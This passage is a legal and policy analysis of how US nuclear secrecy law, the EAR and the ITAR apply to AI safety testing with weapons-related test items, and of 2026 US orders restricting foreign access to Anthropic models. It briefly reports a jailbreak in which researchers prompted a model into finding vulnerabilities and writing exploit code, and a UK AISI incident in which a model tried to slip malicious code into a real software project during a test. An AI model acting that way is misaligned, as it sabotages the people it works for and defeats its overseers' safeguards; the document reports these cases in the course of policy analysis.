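This story is doubtful. Lange, in *Rally 'Round the Cannon*, a column in Princeton's alumni magazine, mentions no classification and writes that the Pakistanis only asked for a copy, which Phillips refused. The physicist Freeman Dyson, who supervised the work, gave it an A and took it out of circulation, and neither the FBI nor any other agency seized it. Phillips contacted the FBI after the approach from Pakistan. Phillips also talked to the press, published a book about the episode and twice ran for Congress, which does not suggest a determined effort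 to suppress the work.

An official may still have judged the paper secret at some point. Under the born-secret doctrine, it could also have been Restricted Data without anyone deciding so, which may be how the story that it was classified began. Either way, the story is poor evidence that the government enforces the doctrine against people who work from public sources. It is also unclear how good the design was, since Dyson thought it was so sketchy that asking whether it would explode made no sense.

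### Does a model communicate?

The main offense punishes whoever "communicates, transmits, or discloses" Restricted Data. A model is not a legal person, so a prosecutor would need to show that a person or company did one of these things. With a closed model, the developer's servers send the answer to the user, which looks a lot like transmitting it. The developer could reply that it did not choose the answer and did not know what it would contain. Warren's ruling that publishing in a magazine counts as communicating does not help much here, because the editors had read what they were about to print.

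Releasing open weights looks more like publication, since the developer decides to give the same file to everyone. But it is less clear that the file is "data concerning" weapon design, because nobody can read a design off the weights and developers generally cannot identify which numbers hold a given fact. The distinction between open and closed models is more useful for explaining who discloses something than for determining what is secret. The statute defines Restricted Data by subject, and a closed model's weights hold the same information whether or not a filter blocks some of its outputs. If weights can be born secret at all, a closed model's weights can be too, and the developer may be unable to keep them lawfully.

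### Who has reason to believe that harm will follow?

The lesser version of the offense requires only "reason to believe" that someone will use the data to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. Zhang and Henderson think Warren more or less assumed this requirement was met once the article had proved dangerous. They suggest a court could do the same with AI developers, especially those that have publicly warned about nuclear risks from their models. As an example, they cite Anthropic's 2024 statement that such risks were getting closer.

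Warren's findings allow a narrower reading. Before the magazine published, officials had told its editors by telephone and again in person that this particular article contained Restricted Data and that publishing it would help other countries. The editors' letter had described the contents as technical information on weapon design. A general warning about future models is much weaker evidence. It would also be odd if speaking openly about a risk made a company easier to prosecute than keeping quiet, though the law might well work that way.

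### Does combining public facts count?

Warren accepted the government's view on combining public facts, but his opinion does not settle how broadly that view applies. On a narrow reading, the article was secret because it contained concepts that had never been public. On a broader reading, selecting and arranging public facts with enough skill can be enough to make an article secret. The passage on the author's skill supports the broader reading, but the formal findings rely mostly on the new concepts.

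A model complicates both. It may have deduced an answer or repeated a passage from its training data, and the developer often can't tell which. A passage from a declassified report isn't Restricted Data, but one from a leak may still be. A large part of the government's case against Morland was that the information was hard to find, and an answer that a public model gives to anyone who asks no longer is. The government dropped that case in 1979 after a second person's description appeared in print. It would probably find it just as hard to defend the secrecy of an answer that several public models give, even though disclosure alone does not end Restricted Data status.

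### The constitutional objections

*'Born Classified'* (Goodale, 1979), a column written during the case, points out that under the born-secret theory the government had to show only that the information met the statutory definition and that the publisher had the required knowledge, not that the information had leaked from government files. Critics object that this extends secrecy from the government's own documents to the thoughts of people who have never worked for it.

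They also object that a broad definition is a poor substitute for proof of harm. In the Pentagon Papers case, Justice Stewart would have required direct, immediate and irreparable damage. DeVolpi and colleagues argue that the government never showed this, because only a large, technically advanced country could have used the article, and only after spending billions of dollars. Warren thought the government had met that standard. On appeal, the government changed its position and argued that the First Amendment does not protect technical information. The court never ruled on that argument. If a court accepted it, the constitutional defense would be of little use to AI companies, because their models' answers to nuclear test questions are highly technical.

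Text written by AI also raises the question of whose speech it is. Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that the First Amendment probably protects such text when people use the model as a tool, though not necessarily as the model's own speech. They think the amendment probably does not protect model weights. The government might therefore have a stronger constitutional argument for restricting open weights than for restricting a model's answers. But its statutory argument is weakest for weights, because it would first have to persuade a court that they are Restricted Data.

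Warren's reasoning remains the best case for the other side. If a disclosure could really help a country build a hydrogen bomb, many judges would be reluctant to allow it. But the argument depends on the size of the danger, and most answers to test questions would help a country much less than Warren believed Morland's article could.

### What the government has said about AI output

The Department of Energy could reduce the uncertainty by explaining how it treats nuclear information from a private company's model, but it does not appear to have done so publicly. Its main classification rule dates from 2018, before the current generation of language models.

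The Department of Energy's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), amended slightly in January 2026, is a policy that applies to work on the department's behalf. Users who are unsure whether something is classified must ask a specialist before they type it in. The policy also warns users that AI tools may produce "controlled information" and tells them to handle any spill of controlled data from a model's output under existing procedures. But it does not specify whether new text can be born secret, and it gives no instructions to private developers.

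The Information Security Oversight Office's *ISOO Notice 2026-01* (2026) forbids officials across the federal government from putting classified material into AI systems not approved for it. The notice deals with secrecy under presidential orders, not the Atomic Energy Act, and does not address the status of text written by a model.

Zhang and Henderson want the government to set clear thresholds and a process that smaller developers can use, because informal conversations with officials may work only for a few large companies. They also doubt that controlling information is the right approach if ordinary people can get nuclear secrets from a model, and suggest that governments may need to focus on later steps toward a weapon.

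### Sending a correct answer abroad

Suppose an American company asks its own model a difficult question about weapon design, a staff physicist marks the answer correct, and the company wants to send the transcript to UK AISI. The dispute over whether a model communicates matters little here, because an employee would send the file.

If Zhang and Henderson are right, the answer has been Restricted Data since the model produced it, and the company cannot send it on its own authority. The company would find it harder than most developers to claim ignorance, since it picked the question because the answer matters for a weapon and had its own physicist check the result. The physicist's mark shows what the company believed it was sending, though it is not official confirmation.

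If the critics are right, the government cannot make a private deduction from public facts secret just by defining it that way, and would have to prove that this transfer would do serious harm. That would be difficult, because Warren's concern was that countries without a hydrogen bomb would get one sooner, and Britain has had one since the 1950s. But the company's free speech claim is weaker than the magazine's was, because The Progressive wanted to inform a public debate and the company wants to send a confidential file to a foreign government.

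The company can also point to the current rule that only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy may classify privately generated information. That is a better argument than Morland had, because lower officials made the classification decision in 1979. A court might still issue a restraining order while it considered the argument.

The British institute might not need the file, because if the model is available in Britain, a tester there can ask it the same question and may get much the same answer. The company's servers would then have sent abroad what its lawyers had told the physicist not to send, and the company would still have to argue about whether a model communicates.

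## How US export rules treat chemical and biological test items

Chemistry and biology have no counterpart to Restricted Data, so a company can normally show a question about making a toxin to any American. Export rules become a concern when a foreign person sees it. Roughly, the Commerce Department's EAR cover how to make dangerous pathogens and toxins, and the State Department's ITAR cover how to turn them into weapons. A company has to check both, and the ITAR have far fewer exceptions.

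### Making a toxin: the EAR

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the EAR and keeps a list of controlled goods and software, and the "technology" needed to develop, produce or use them. The bureau's *Part 734*, which sets out the scope of the EAR, excludes information that does not meet the definition of technology. A question about the symptoms a toxin causes and a test score are therefore probably unrestricted. A grading guide that lists the steps of a production process is much more likely to count as technology.

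Whether a company needs a license depends on the toxin and the country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 742* covers technology for producing or disposing of listed pathogens and toxins. For most of them, a company needs a license to export to any country outside the Australia Group, whose 43 members coordinate controls on chemical and biological goods. Two toxins, identified in a Federal Register rule (2024) as ricin and saxitoxin, require a license for all destinations, including Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom.

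The chemical rules are similar. Exporters need a license to send technology for making chemical weapons precursors to countries outside the Australia Group. The requirement also covers know-how about plants that make these precursors, including staff training and "consultation on specific problems". If a test asks a model to troubleshoot such a plant, the transcript could count as controlled know-how.

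Until December 2023, a company needed a license to send pathogen or toxin technology anywhere, even to an ally. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Allied Governments Favorable Treatment* (2023) explains why the bureau eased this requirement for allies. In 2021 the bureau approved about 1,000 applications to export these pathogens, toxins and related technology to Australia Group members and rejected none, so it concluded that the exports carried little risk. It kept the requirement for ricin and saxitoxin because of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans chemical weapons.

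When an export does need a license, officials ask whether it would make a "material contribution" to chemical or biological weapons, and refuse if it would. They consider the stated use, the recipient's reliability and ability to store the material securely, and the export controls of the recipient's country. A government testing institute in an allied country should do well on all these factors. But the listed factors do not include the benefits of an export, so an applicant can't be sure officials will give much weight to the value of a safer AI model.

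The EAR also apply to foreign material while it is in the United States. If a British tester brings a question about ricin that was written in Britain to San Francisco, taking it home counts as a US export.

### Turning it into a weapon: the ITAR

The State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls runs the ITAR, which cover everything on the US Munitions List. Chemical and biological agents are in Category XIV of that list. Bloomfield and colleagues write that the category covers biological agents designed or modified for military purposes. It leaves out several industrial chemicals that have been used as weapons, including chlorine and phosgene.

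The controlled information, called "technical data", is whatever someone would need to design, develop, produce or operate the articles on the list. A question about growing a bacterium would normally fall under the EAR, but one about making it more effective as a weapon may fall under the ITAR. The EAR do not apply to items that the State Department controls exclusively, so a single fact should fall under only one regime, but a long test item can easily contain facts from both. Testers particularly want to know whether a model can help with the later stages of a weapons project, so some of the most informative items are likely to fall under the ITAR.

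The ITAR have no equivalent of the Australia Group rule. Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, warns its staff in *Export Control Regulatory Agencies* that nearly all exports of items on the Munitions List need a license. The State Department generally refuses licenses for countries under US arms embargoes, which include China. Canada, Britain and Australia have exemptions from parts of the ITAR, but Bloomfield and colleagues note that these don't cover controlled information about biological agents.

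### Citizenship and deemed exports

Under the EAR, a deemed export can occur when a foreign person inspects something that reveals technology, or receives the technology through a spoken or written exchange. Reading a question on a colleague's screen or hearing the answer in a meeting is enough. Giving someone a password can require the same authorization as giving them the file, if the sender knows that an unauthorized release will follow.

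The two regimes treat people with more than one nationality differently, as Boston College's *Key Definitions* shows. Under the EAR, the export counts as going to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Under the ITAR, it counts as going to every country where the person holds permanent residency or has ever held citizenship. The University of Pittsburgh's staff guidance, *Deemed Exports*, says the State Department also considers the country of birth. The regulation, as reproduced by the customs website CustomsMobile, mentions only citizenship and permanent residency, though in practice these often cover the country of birth.

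The Commerce Department treats a biologist in Toronto who used to be a Chinese citizen and is now only a Canadian citizen as Canadian, so a company in San Francisco can discuss most toxin questions with them without a license. The State Department treats the same person as both Canadian and Chinese, so an application for a license to discuss weaponization with them would fall under its general policy of denial for China. The company might reasonably keep the biologist out of the whole project, because a conversation about production could turn to weapons.

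The limits on sharing items with foreign nationals don't apply to US green card holders under either regime, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs* confirm this for the EAR. A Chinese citizen with a green card may therefore see an item that a Canadian on a work visa may not.

The EAR and the ITAR differ in the same way abroad. If a British institute lawfully receives an American item and shows it to a French employee, that is a "deemed reexport". Under the EAR, the institute can generally show the item to permanent staff who are nationals only of close US allies. It can also show it to other permanent staff who hold a British security clearance or have passed certain screening, if it has procedures to prevent leaks. Under *22 C.F.R. § 120.51*, the ITAR again count every current and former citizenship, though an arrangement between the US and British governments eases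 this for some British employers.

British testers may also want to mix American items into their own question bank. When they pass the combined bank on, the EAR do not apply if controlled American technology makes up 25 percent or less of its value, or 10 percent or less for a few embargoed countries. Someone must first file a one-time report with the bureau. The rule was clearly not written for test banks, and the value of a single question is hard to determine.

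### Public information and research

The EAR do not cover unclassified technology that is "published", meaning available to the public without restrictions on sharing it further. Technology can be published through libraries, open conferences or public websites. Submitting a manuscript to a journal also counts as publishing if the author intends the contents to become public on acceptance. The ITAR's "public domain" exclusion is narrower. According to Just Security, it depends on particular channels, such as bookstores, public libraries and university research, so information on a website may meet the EAR standard but not the ITAR one.

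A company could need a license to email a toxin question to one trusted biologist in Brazil, which is not in the Australia Group, but the EAR would stop applying to the question if the company put it on its public website. Commerce has closed this gap for one kind of information, files that are ready to use in machines that make firearms, which remain controlled even when they are online, but it has not done so for toxins. Publishing a dangerous question to share it legally would be reckless, so in practice the exclusion helps mostly with published benchmarks, which already omit the most dangerous material.

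Fundamental research is the other large exclusion. It covers technology that arises from research in science, engineering or mathematics, if scientists ordinarily publish such results and the researchers have accepted no restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. It has two problems for safety testers. The exclusion ends as soon as the company decides to keep a result private, as a responsible company would with its most worrying results. It also covers only what the research produces, so if the researchers need someone else's controlled protocol, giving it to a foreign member of the team is still an export.

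The EAR give some relief to researchers who voluntarily ask the US government to review a paper before publication, treating their work as intended for publication if they release it in line with that review. This could help with a paper about test methods, though the answer key would presumably stay private.

Part 734 also has an exclusion for work on technical standards, but it does not apply to pathogen and toxin technology. It applies only to technology under the lightest controls and to a few other categories, such as some encryption and spacecraft technology. The exclusion would otherwise seem to suit shared AI tests, because it covers procedures for checking whether a product conforms to a published standard.

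### Sharing with governments and international bodies

If the recipient is a government, a company may be able to use License Exception GOV. The rule is in *§ 740.11 Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, in the eCFR, the online edition of the Code of Federal Regulations. One provision lets an American company send most items to an agency of a "cooperating government" for the agency's official use within the territory of a cooperating government. Cooperating governments are the national governments of Singapore, Taiwan and a group of countries that mostly belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates controls on arms and dual-use goods.

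Bloomfield and colleagues describe GOV as a route for governments working on counterproliferation or biodefense. The provision on cooperating governments is broader and requires only official use. Its exclusions include nuclear nonproliferation items but not pathogen and toxin technology. One exclusion refers to a list in another exception, eCFR's *§ 740.20 License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization (STA)*, but that list consists largely of firearms and related equipment. GOV therefore appears to let an American company send even a ricin item to UK AISI, though a careful company would ask the bureau first because ricin is also subject to controls under the Chemical Weapons Convention. STA eases many other exports to allies, but it excludes most pathogen and toxin technology.

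GOV also names several international organizations, but most of the permissions are narrow.

| Body | What GOV allows | Could it receive a private toxin question? |
|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency and Euratom, which inspect nuclear sites | Goods and software for nuclear safeguards | No, because this part does not cover technology |
| Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons | Mainly equipment for inspections, and technology for training inspectors or relating to an inspection site | Only for those purposes |
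| NATO agencies | Most items, for official use | Apparently yes |
| A civil body whose members are all cooperating governments, such as the European Space Agency | The same as for a cooperating government | Apparently yes |
| United Nations and World Bank | Nothing under the provision on cooperating governments | No |

The last two rows matter most for a future AI treaty. The treaty's secretariat could count as a cooperating government only if every member state counted as one. If China joined, the secretariat would no longer qualify, even if none of its Chinese staff ever saw a test.

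The GOV exception allows US agencies to export items for official programs with foreign governments or international organizations, if the law authorizes the program and the President controls it by other means. CAISI might therefore be able to send a partner test items that it owns. It could not use the exception to forward a company's items, because the exception does not apply when an agency acts as a "transmittal agent" for a private party.

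GOV also has a provision for companies with contracts to support such programs, but it excludes anything under chemical or biological weapons controls. Another provision, without that exclusion, allows a company to transfer technology if its contract with a US agency calls for the transfer. It is unclear how far Commerce would let an AI company rely on this provision.

Under eCFR's *§ 740.2 Restrictions on all License Exceptions*, the government can suspend or revoke any license exception without notice on national security or foreign policy grounds. A company can accept that risk, but a treaty that relied on shared tests would be fragile if one member could end the sharing at any time.

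### Multiyear licenses and encrypted files

For everything else, the company needs a license. Bloomfield and colleagues note that both agencies can grant authorizations that last several years and cover repeated transfers to named foreign parties. After the first approval, the company does not have to ask again for each disclosure. This suits a stable team with a few foreign members, but it does not help a company that wants to bring in a new specialist a week before a release. A license also covers only specified information. If a new model produces information outside the license, the company may have to withhold the transcript from the foreign specialist who wrote the prompt.

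Encryption solves a smaller problem. Under the EAR, sending or storing technology abroad is not an export if four conditions hold:

- the technology is unclassified;
- it stays encrypted all the way from the sender to the intended recipient, and no third party has the means to decrypt it;
- the encryption meets a US government standard or is at least as good;
- nobody intentionally stores it in a country under a US arms embargo.

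The ITAR have a similar carve-out. An American company can therefore keep its test items on a server in Ireland, or email them to an American employee visiting London. A British tester could even hold an encrypted copy, because being able to reach the encrypted file does not count as a release. Once the tester gets the key and opens the file, the company needs whatever authorization it would have needed without the encryption. The ITAR expressly treat the release of previously encrypted technical data as an export. Encryption therefore doesn't solve the usual legal problem, which is letting the intended recipients read the file.

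### What Americans may assist

Another EAR rule prohibits "US persons" anywhere in the world from providing a service without authorization if they know that it "may assist or benefit" the design, development or production of biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Because the rule covers activities, it can apply even if no controlled information changes hands. An American who works for UK AISI in London is subject to it.

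Read literally, the rule could cover an American who persuades a model to describe how to modify a pathogen, since that person has, in a sense, obtained help with designing a weapon. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that this should not count, because testing a model is fundamentally different from developing a weapon. That seems right, and prosecutors seem very unlikely to charge someone who did this in good faith for a safety team. But the rule has no express exception for testing, so a cautious lawyer may tell researchers to avoid the most serious questions.

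A similar rule covers goods and information. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes that the EAR have had "catch-all" controls on weapons uses for more than 30 years. These can apply to any American item, even one not on the control list, if the exporter knows about the weapons use. An otherwise unrestricted test question could therefore need a license if the company knew that the foreign laboratory receiving it was working on a weapon.

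### One toxin question, five readers

Suppose an American company in San Francisco writes a question about how to solve a problem in toxin production. The answer comes from unpublished laboratory experience, and the company keeps it private. The company wants to show the question and answer to a tester in London and four other people in San Francisco. None of the five has a US green card or a past citizenship that would affect how the rules apply.

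The table's middle columns show the result under the EAR, which depends on the toxin. The last column is for a longer version of the item, whose answer also explains how to make the toxin more effective as a weapon.

| Reader | EAR: ricin or saxitoxin | EAR: another toxin on the list | ITAR: longer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian colleague | License | No license | State Department approval; the Canadian exemption does not help |
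| UK AISI tester | License, unless GOV applies | No license | State Department approval; the British exemption does not help |
| Indian postdoctoral researcher | License | No license | State Department approval |
| Chinese national | License, with an extra review for China | License, with an extra review for China | General policy of denial |
| Brazilian official of a UN body | License; GOV does not help | License | State Department approval |

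India's membership in the Australia Group, recognized in a Commerce Department rule quoted by Visual Compliance, explains the Indian researcher's perhaps surprising result. For the UN official, nationality matters more than the employer. A Swiss colleague from the same office could see the item in the third column without a license, because Switzerland is in the Australia Group. This would be awkward for an international secretariat, which is supposed to treat its staff alike.

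The license requirement also applies regardless of what the reader already knows. Even if the Canadian is a leading expert on ricin, the company needs a license to show them its answer for checking.

### Do the rules make testing worse?

Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that rules meant to stop the spread of biological weapons may be increasing the danger. A single round of testing may need several authorizations from two agencies, because prompts, transcripts and reports pass between the developer, outside testers and government partners. Fixing the model's safeguards afterward can involve more transfers. If an authorization would not arrive in time for a foreign specialist to take part, a company can delay its release, use only Americans and get a worse test, or risk breaking the law.

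The argument is stronger for the ITAR than for the EAR. The foreign specialists Bloomfield and colleagues mention first come from Canada, Britain and the European Union, and since 2023 the EAR have let these people see most pathogen and toxin technology without a license. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that this may be enough for companies whose foreign staff come mainly from such countries. Their example is a Canadian who writes prompts about ricin, one of the two toxins that still need a license. The EAR remain an obstacle for specialists from China, Brazil and other countries outside the Australia Group. Even British specialists need approval for weaponization questions. Bloomfield and colleagues do not name a company that has delayed or shortened a test because of these rules, so the size of the effect is unknown.

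OpenAI's letter of October 2025 is the best public evidence that companies find the rules a practical problem. Lehane listed the rules among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing", and the request for general authorizations covered "other sensitive domains" as well as CBRN work. OpenAI also asked for legal immunity for responsible companies that test whether their models produce child abuse material. Those testers face a similar problem because the material is illegal. OpenAI has an interest in lighter regulation, and it sought many other changes in the letter that are unrelated to safety. Still, its request for authorizations was specific and limited to work with vetted staff.

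Bloomfield and colleagues also argue that the rules give companies a reason to find out what their models can do before release, because a company may be responsible for an unlawful export if its public model gives controlled biological information to a foreign user. They therefore want the agencies to keep the threat of liability but make testing easier through guidance and narrow exemptions for approved testers.

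### When the model is the exporter's problem

In an experiment by the Law Reform Institute, models from four US developers all produced information that the ITAR would probably cover, which suggests that this liability is more than theoretical. The institute had help from a specialist who had previously analyzed for the State Department whether items fell under the ITAR. It has not disclosed which Munitions List categories it tested, to avoid providing a guide to getting around the rules, so the experiment does not show whether any model produced controlled information about chemical or biological weapons.

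The institute argues in Just Security that the definitions depend on the subject of the information, so it makes no difference whether a person or a model wrote it. It is less clear who the exporter is, since a model cannot hold a license and the foreign user is the recipient. The EAR define the exporter as the person in the United States with authority to decide on and control sending items out of the country. The institute thinks this is most plausibly the company that developed and released the model, at least when the company runs the model itself. Civil liability for export violations is strict, so the company could be liable even if a user tricked the model into answering.

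The institute thinks a model can produce controlled information even if it learned everything from public sources, because combining public facts can create such information. The government argued much the same in the Progressive case. The institute also thinks that an answer doesn't count as published just because anyone can use the model, since each answer goes to one person. This second argument seems weaker for an answer that the model gives to everyone who asks, but a company could not safely rely on that.

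The same reasoning applies inside the company, where a foreign employee who gets a controlled answer from an unreleased model may have received a deemed export. The institute recommends a "technology control plan", which universities and defense companies already use. For an AI company, it would include detailed logs, staff screening, security measures, training and regular audits. Such a plan can prevent accidents, but it can't authorize a foreign specialist on a CBRN test team to read answers that need a license, even though reading them is the specialist's job.

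### Whether either agency has issued guidance

Neither agency appears to have published guidance on AI safety tests since these requests. Just Security reported that neither had issued authoritative guidance on model outputs. As of August 17, 2026, the EAR's list of activities that are not exports had no entry for AI testing, and the versions of GOV and STA in force that summer did not mention it. The State Department does not seem to have created an ITAR exemption for it. The June 2026 directive on foreign nationals' access to AI models restricted that access and did not provide the missing guidance or exemption.

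A company can still privately ask the bureau to classify an item or give an advisory opinion on whether it needs a license, or ask the State Department to formally decide whether something falls under the ITAR. Either agency may already have answered such a request from an AI company without the public knowing. But the bureau warns companies in its regulations not to treat its classifications and opinions as rulings that an item is subject to the EAR. Asking about items one by one is also not very practical for a test with hundreds of them and new transcripts for every model.

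## The 2026 US orders that kept foreign nationals and British testers from AI models

A foreign tester who has lawfully received the test questions still needs access to a model. In 2026 the US government twice restricted that access. In June the Commerce Department issued a binding order that barred every foreign person in the world from two Anthropic models unless the company got a license. Officials were worried about hacking, not weapons of mass destruction, but testers who lost access could not run weapons tests on the models either. The order lasted 18 days. In September the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI, without ordering them, to keep new models from UK AISI until US agencies had tested them.

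### The directive of June 12

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. UK AISI had access before the launch. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) lists the institute among the testers who together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards.

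On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes its main sentence, which required an "individually-validated license" before the models could go to "any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement expressly included deemed exports, so it covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. It applied "until further notice", and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. He did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

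This was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a single company privately that it needs a license for a particular export. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, as Just Security notes. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal bases for the Anthropic letter:

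- Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets the department require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.
- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. But it knows of no precedent for using that worry to require a license for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

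The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company therefore switched off both models that night for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

### The reported concern and Anthropic's objection

An unnamed official gave the fullest early account of the government's reasons in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). The official said another company claimed to have found a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards. The administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. It now wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, which the official thought might take a few weeks.

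Anthropic later identified the source as a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 into finding several software vulnerabilities and writing code that showed how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. It argued that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases. It also objected to the procedure, saying that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

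Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in downplaying the finding. But it reports that researchers at CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and he pointed to CAISI as the body that makes such assessments. Both accounts could be true, because officials may think that even very strong safeguards have an unacceptable gap.

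In a letter of June 18, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of Congress from both parties asked to see the department's evidence. They also asked whether other models had the same capability, what would persuade the department to lift the controls, and whether it had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act sets out for emerging technology. Kessler testified that there was no interagency review and that none was required for the kind of letter that imposed the controls (S&P Global, 2026). License applications, however, go to the State, Defense and Energy departments for review. The department could therefore impose the restriction alone, but a company that wanted permission to share would normally have to satisfy all four departments.

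### Whether using a model is an export

The order also depended on a contested reading of the export rules. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person. Fable users type prompts and read answers without seeing the model's weights or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes calling this a release of the model as "a considerable stretch".

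Past practice mostly supports this view. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export. In 2016 it added that merely having potential access to technology is not a release. Congress has been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau power over remote access. That suggests the bill's sponsors thought the bureau lacked that power.

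The government's best reply is probably to point to distillation, which means training a new model on a very large number of another model's answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this to its models. In response, the Harvard essay compares distillation to reverse engineering ordinary software. The deemed export rule doesn't cover finished programs, even though engineers can sometimes work backward from them to the source code.

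The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that an AI model's individual answers might count as controlled technology. The Law Reform Institute takes a similar view of model outputs. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves and did not identify any controlled answers.

On June 23 a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. The government withdrew the controls a week later, which left a court little reason to rule on the order. If the critics are right, Commerce could restrict a transfer of model weights to a foreign institute but could not require a license for sending prompts to the company's servers. That limit would help weapons testers less than other users, because the answers they receive may themselves be controlled.

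### The terms on which the controls ended

The government eased the restrictions in two steps. On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes. The letter removed the Mythos 5 license requirement for organizations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic described the approved organizations as American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 had stronger safeguards but stayed restricted, presumably because its users were members of the public whom nobody had vetted.

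The third letter, dated June 30, ended the requirement for both models, including for deemed exports. According to DW, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. The second letter had already mentioned a commitment to work with the government on standards and releases.

Anthropic's own account adds detail. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, which blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests. It also promised the US government:

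- earlier access to important new models and their safeguards;
- prompt notice of serious jailbreaks;
- staff and computing power for government testing.

In its announcement, Anthropic made no similar promises to other governments. Some of the commitments built on earlier work with US agencies, so it is hard to tell how much the company conceded to get the controls lifted.

Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1. Mythos 5 at first returned only to the approved American organizations, while Anthropic worked with the government on access for foreign partners. A foreign organization could be legally free to receive the model and still have to wait for it. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) did not have to wait long. Its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes an incident, identified in July, in which Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real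 software project during a cybersecurity test.

### The September request

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on September 1 without giving it to UK AISI. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute before a release. The omission mattered especially for weapons testing because the model is meant for life sciences as well as cybersecurity, and Anthropic treats it as over its lower threshold for help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic said only American organizations had the model so far, and that it was working with the US government to include international partners. The same week, UK AISI tested OpenAI's new Astra model.

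On September 22 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House's cybersecurity office, had asked both companies not to share new models with UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. A senior US official said the purpose was to make sure American systems were secure before partners got the models, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model".

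It is unclear whether the government had also asked Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) treats the White House's intervention as the cause, but the request became public more than three weeks after Mythos 5.1 launched. Officials may well have asked in private beforehand. The official's description of a standing policy is consistent with that explanation, but less consistent with UK AISI's early access to Astra, unless US agencies had already finished testing Astra.

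There is similar uncertainty about the models launched on September 22. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Opus 5.5 was the second model Anthropic had kept from the institute in a month, and that OpenAI's new models were also off limits. Neither company confirmed this.

On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request. When the Straits Times carried the news the next day, the White House, OpenAI and Anthropic had not yet responded to questions about it. Butcher adds that the reversal also covered Google DeepMind's unreleased models and followed private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister.

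### Orders, requests and the space between them

None of these reports mentions a statute, license requirement or penalty behind the September request. Butcher calls it an order, but the companies could apparently have refused without breaking any law, whereas Anthropic could not legally have refused the June directive.

| Period in 2026 | US government action | Binding? | UK AISI's access |
|---|---|---|---|
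| Before June 12 | Asked developers to submit models for voluntary review | No | Tested Fable 5's safeguards before launch |
| June 12 to 30 | Required a license for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Yes | Barred without a license; no reported exemption |
| July and August | Had lifted the requirement | No restriction | Tested Mythos 5 |
| September to early October | Asked for US testing first | No | Tested Astra; did not get Mythos 5.1 before release and reportedly did not get the September 22 models |
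| From October 11 | Reportedly withdrew the request | No | Developers may again share unreleased models |

In practice, requests and orders differ less than the table suggests, and a company that received the September request had good reason to take it seriously. The June order followed a request that Anthropic had turned down. OpenAI complied with a separate request that month and limited the release of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had vetted. In July a White House official told Quartz (2026) that dealings with the government were voluntary and that companies alone decided when and how to release models. But Kessler told Congress that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary process.

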